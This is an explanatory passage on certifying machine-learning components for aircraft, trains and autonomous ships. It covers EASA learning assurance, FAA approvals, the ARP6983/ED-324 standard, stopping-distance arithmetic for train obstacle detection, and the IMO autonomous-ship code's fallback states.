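Suppose a neural network guides an airliner towards a runway using camera images, and fog hides the runway when the aircraft is 60 m above the ground. At 72 m/s (140 knots) on the usual 3-degree path, the aircraft descends 3.8 m every second, so it reaches the ground in 16 seconds. The safe response is a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again. A go-around needs engines and attitude sensors but not the camera, so the aircraft can still perform one after the network fails.

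After a go-around, an aircraft must still land before its fuel runs out. An airliner with 30 minutes of fuel left that needs 12 minutes for each new approach can try twice more. The monitors in the 2026 landing study rejected 41 percent of images, and if every rejection triggered a go-around, the aircraft would never land. It needs another way to land, such as a pilot, a radio landing beam or an airport with better visibility. Garmin's Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified for small aircraft in 2020, is an example of a complete fallback. If the pilot passes out, a passenger presses a button, and the system picks an airport, lands and stops on the runway. It uses satellite navigation and a radar altimeter rather than a neural network that looks for the runway.

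### Why DO-178C does not fit

Airborne software normally has to follow DO-178C, a standard that requires engineers to trace each requirement to code and tests. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. For example, if every test of a blade guard keeps the cover closed, the instruction that cuts the power when the cover opens never runs, and engineers can see from the gap in coverage that a test is missing.

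A neural network has no separate code for conditions such as fog or a short runway. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 percent coverage. Engineers can still use DO-178C for the program that multiplies the weights, but not to judge whether the weights are right.

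### Learning assurance step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) fills this gap with learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns from data. For the runway network, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers derive what the network must do from the aircraft's safety assessment, such as how accurately it must locate the runway. They also define its operational design domain (ODD).
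2. **Data.** They collect images that cover the domain, check the labels, and keep separate sets for training, validation and testing. They document where each image came from.
3. **Training.** They choose the type of network and the performance measures, and record the settings and software so that they can trace each version of the network to the data that produced it.
4. **Verification of the trained model.** They test it on independent data, check how it responds to noise and small changes, and put a number on how much worse it may perform on new images.
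5. **Implementation.** They convert the model for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. **Integration.** They test the converted model on that computer and then in the complete system. If they later change the computer, they have to work out which evidence they need to produce again.

The process diagram is shaped like a W. Its first V runs from requirements down to training and back up to a verified model, and the second covers implementation and integration.

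Step 4 contains the hardest requirement. In 2021 EASA described guaranteeing adequate performance on unseen data as the main challenge, in a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021). A simple generalisation bound shows why. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error in training + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of independent training examples and M is the number of different networks that training could have produced. A tiny network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so ln M is about 55,450. With 100,000 training images and 95 percent confidence, the error on new images could be up to 53 percentage points higher than in training, which is useless as a guarantee.

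If engineers instead test the finished network on 100,000 images that were not used in training, M is 1 and the margin shrinks to 0.4 points. Both results assume that the images come from the same conditions as those in service, which engineers cannot check with the formula.

EASA will initially accept only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also excludes learned components at design assurance levels A and B, which cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A designer who wants to use a network in such a function may be able to pair it with a verified backup, as ASTM F3269 describes for unmanned aircraft, but cannot claim a lower assurance level for the network merely because it is part of a larger system.

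### Who has authority

EASA (2026) also classifies AI into four levels by how decisions are divided between people and machines. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Level | Division of authority | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers or analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts recorded approaches by weather |
| 1 | AI informs or advises, and a person decides | Marks the runway on the pilot's display |
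| 2 | AI decides or acts while a person oversees it | Steers towards the runway while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Lands an aircraft that has no pilot |

These levels measure how much authority a system has, not how much harm its failure could cause. A Level 1 display could still cause a crash if it marked a taxiway as the runway and the pilot could not see well enough to notice. Engineers therefore need to set the design assurance level separately, based on the consequences of failure.

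The EU's AI Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, so EASA is translating the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into aviation rules. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and would be open for consultation for three months. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for particular domains. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists the regulations it intends to amend, including those on airworthiness, flight operations, drones and air traffic management. EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work lists the first proposal but not the second.

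On 3 June 2026, EASA released the proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, and comments closed on 12 August. It extends EASA's technical guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the user is remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts (EASA, 2026). The guidance is still under consultation, so it does not yet give anyone a route to approval for a pilotless airliner.

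### The FAA and the cruise-level network

The FAA is starting with individual applications of AI and expects to write general rules later. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The first approvals will cover only learned AI. In its 2024 roadmap, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that a system that keeps learning may get worse and weaken its original safety profile.

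Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, took an early application through this process. Its software recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function because an error would do little harm. The function has design assurance level D, the second lowest. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and method, and test results. The two then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, a document for settling new certification questions.

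Bezzecchi and colleagues see this as proof that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms. However, Cofer works for Collins, and the issue paper approves a way of showing compliance, not the finished product. The function also suits a learned component unusually well, because engineers can run the original algorithm to get the right answer for any input, which no algorithm can do for a photograph of a runway in fog. The table behind ACAS Xu similarly gave its designers answers to train on.

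Flight trials have gone much further than approvals. In 2020 Airbus finished a project in which an A350 took off and landed automatically using cameras. The project made more than 500 flights. About 450 collected video, and six tested the automatic functions, with five take-offs and landings each. Even if all 30 landings were perfect, the failure rate could still be as high as one in ten under the rule of three.

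### The joint standard

Manufacturers want to certify a system once for both the US and Europe. They can do this for ordinary software because both regulators accept DO-178C. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a counterpart for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Its first edition would cover aircraft and air traffic management, but only up to level C and only for models that learn from labelled examples and do not adapt in service. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), posted in June 2026, still lists ED-324 as under development.

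The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model, when the regulator needs to know how the finished model behaves. It wants developers to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes and the completeness of its data, and then show that the installed system meets them. This concern is reasonable because a sound process does not determine exactly what a network learns. Repeated training on the same data gave the small citation network different weights each time.

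Testing the finished model has limits too. Aviation's usual targets are about 10⁻³ failures per hour for minor failures (level D) and 10⁻⁵ for major ones (level C). By the rule of three, showing that a function meets these targets takes 3,000 failure-free hours for level D and 300,000 for level C. Level B, at 10⁻⁷, would take 30 million. Regulators will need another kind of evidence above level C, and the joint committee has not agreed what it should be.

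### Driverless metros and open railways

Kobe in Japan opened a driverless train line in 1981 and Lille in France in 1983, both with conventional control logic. The signalling system tracks every train and keeps them a safe distance apart. Tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people off the track, so the train rarely needs to detect anything in front of it.

An ordinary regional line has level crossings and open embankments. Global Railway Review's *AI project to facilitate the advancement of driverless regional trains launched* lists people, fallen trees and mudslides among the things a train there must recognise. Signalling cannot detect most of them. The German research project safe.trAIn (2025) assumes that only machine learning can recognise them.

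Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so a train might brake at 0.9 m/s² where a car could manage 7. Suppose the system takes two seconds to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes. At 160 km/h (44.4 m/s), the train needs

44.4 × 2 + 44.4² / (2 × 0.9) = 1,186 m

to stop. It needs 484 m at 100 km/h and 91 m at 40 km/h.

Makers of long-range automotive lidars typically give their range as about 250 m for dark objects, which is enough for a train travelling at 70 km/h to stop. A train travelling at 160 km/h that braked on detecting a person at 250 m would still be moving at 148 km/h when it reached them. Sounding the horn would help more than braking, because the person would have almost six seconds to step aside.

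Cameras can see farther, but only with a narrow field of view. In an image 3,840 pixels wide, a person 1,186 m away is about 1.5 pixels across with a 60-degree lens and nine with a 10-degree lens. But on a curve with a radius of 1,500 m, the track leaves the narrower image after about 260 m unless the camera turns. CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, about the EU project SMART2, identifies range and field of vision as obstacles to detecting objects beyond the stopping distance. An earlier project, SMART, had a design target of 1,000 m, but rail researchers have published few measurements of how often a system detects a person at such distances.

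Human drivers cannot stop in time at 160 km/h either, especially at night. A railway could therefore require only that the machine detect obstacles at least as well as a driver. That would be easier to achieve than seeing 1.2 km ahead, but someone would first have to measure how well drivers detect obstacles. The comparison should also include what drivers do after a collision, such as noticing it, stopping and warning other trains.

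### From safe.trAIn to the shunting yard

safe.trAIn set out to show how a railway could approve learned obstacle detection. Its partners designed a fully automated regional train as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field, according to DIN's *safe.trAIn*, from the German standards institute. This tests the safety argument, but a virtual railway cannot establish how often the detector would miss people on a real one.

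*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses a driverless regional train to illustrate one way to build such an argument. Engineers list the known weaknesses of learned components and show that each is absent or under control. For example, if few training images show people lying on the track, the engineers have to collect more such images and test the detector on them separately. Like a fixed list of tests, the method covers only weaknesses that somebody has already thought of.

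EN 50716, the European standard for railway software published in 2023, did not settle how to approve such a detector. More than a year later, safe.trAIn reported that rail still had no safety standard for AI-based perception. EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced, had advised against using AI to correct faults in safety-related software at any of the four integrity levels.

A later German project, AutomatedTrain, has an easier task. Its trains drive without passengers between stations and sidings at up to 40 km/h, a speed at which they can stop within 91 m. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German railway's digitalisation programme, says the signalling system is assumed to prevent collisions between trains, so the obstacle detector does not have to. Engineers finished the laboratory phase and began equipping two prototype trains, with results due at the InnoTrans trade fair in September 2026.

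A train can brake when its control system has low confidence in its output, but stopping can cause danger and delay. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, and if the train stops between stations for long, some may climb out onto the track. A stopped train also blocks the line. If trains run every ten minutes, a false alarm that takes 20 minutes to clear holds up at least two more.

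### The IMO code for autonomous ships

A large ship may travel up to 15 times its length before full reverse power stops it, which is 4.5 km for a 300 m ship. Once stopped, it drifts with wind and current. A ship drifting towards the coast at 1 m/s from 9 km away would run aground in two and a half hours. Near a port, it may have only minutes. In March 2024 the container ship Dali, which had a full crew, lost power while leaving Baltimore. The crew dropped an anchor, but the ship hit a bridge about four minutes after the first blackout, killing six road workers.

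In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships; the text is in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

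The code distinguishes problems in one system from problems that affect the whole ship. Each autonomous system has its own operational design domain (ODD), and the ship has an operational envelope, a description of what it can and cannot do safely. If the cameras cannot see through fog but the radar still works, the ship is in a degraded state and may continue within its envelope. If the radar fails too and the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it must enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. If the fallback also fails, for instance because the ship has anchored and the anchor drags, the crew or remote operators follow a contingency plan.

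The chapter on fallback states leaves the choice of manoeuvre to designers, who might have the ship hold position with thrusters, anchor, or head slowly for open water. They have to assess the risk of each state and be able to test it. Depending on that assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at all times. A single fallback may not be enough because a ship cannot anchor in deep water or use its thrusters in a blackout.

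Under the code, every ship must have a human master, who may be ashore but must have the means to intervene. Crew and remote operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take control, but the code does not specify how long that is. It also addresses the staffing problem that San Francisco's robotaxis exposed. If a remote centre approved to control one ship takes on a second, the authority may need to review the assumptions behind its approval. The ship must also keep at least 30 days of logs detailed enough to reconstruct its automated decisions.

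### Evidence from voyages

The IMO acknowledges that fully crewless ships are still rare (PortCalls, *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*, 2026). In 2022 the gas carrier Prism Courage sailed from the Gulf of Mexico to South Korea with a crew on board, using navigation software from the Korean company Avikus for about half of the 20,000 km. By Avikus's own account, the software avoided other ships about 100 times and cut fuel use by around 7 percent. The crew could step in at any time, and 100 encounters are too few to establish a low failure rate.

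The safety case for a crewless ship has to cover breakdowns that a crew would normally fix. The Mayflower, a 15 m research vessel with no one on board, turned back from its first attempt to cross the Atlantic in 2021 after part of its generator's exhaust system broke. On its second attempt in 2022, electrical faults forced it to divert first to the Azores and then to Halifax in Canada. The navigation software did not cause any of these problems, and an engineer on board might have repaired the faults at sea.

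### What carries over between domains

Verified backups, runtime monitors and planned fallback states are useful for aircraft, trains and ships, but the time available determines which fallback works. A remote operator who needs two minutes to understand a problem can help a ship that is hours from the coast but not an aircraft 16 seconds from the ground. People at sea may also respond more slowly. If an officer needs ten minutes to reach the bridge at night and get used to the dark, a ship at 15 knots covers 4.6 km in the meantime, so its software has to raise the alarm at least ten minutes before the officer has to act.

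Pilots, train drivers and ships' officers train for emergencies, whereas a car owner may never have practised taking over from the automation. But training alone does not always prevent an accident. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, which hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. EASA warns that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

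Traffic control makes some fallbacks safer. Controllers can clear other aircraft out of the way of one in trouble, and railway signals hold back the trains behind a stopped one. Cars and most ships on the open sea must instead rely on others to notice them. Traffic control can also become a bottleneck. If an airport handles 40 landings an hour and low sun causes errors in the same network in a quarter of the aircraft, controllers must fit in ten extra approaches that hour, much as Waymo's assistants had a sudden backlog during the blackout.

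Few ships are identical, as is true of chemical plants, so evidence about them builds up slowly. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day completes 300,000 hours in a month. Ten sister ships that each sail 6,000 hours a year take five years to do the same. Shipping companies cannot rely on the cars' results instead, because a network that reliably detects pedestrians on a street has not been shown to detect a small wooden fishing boat among waves.
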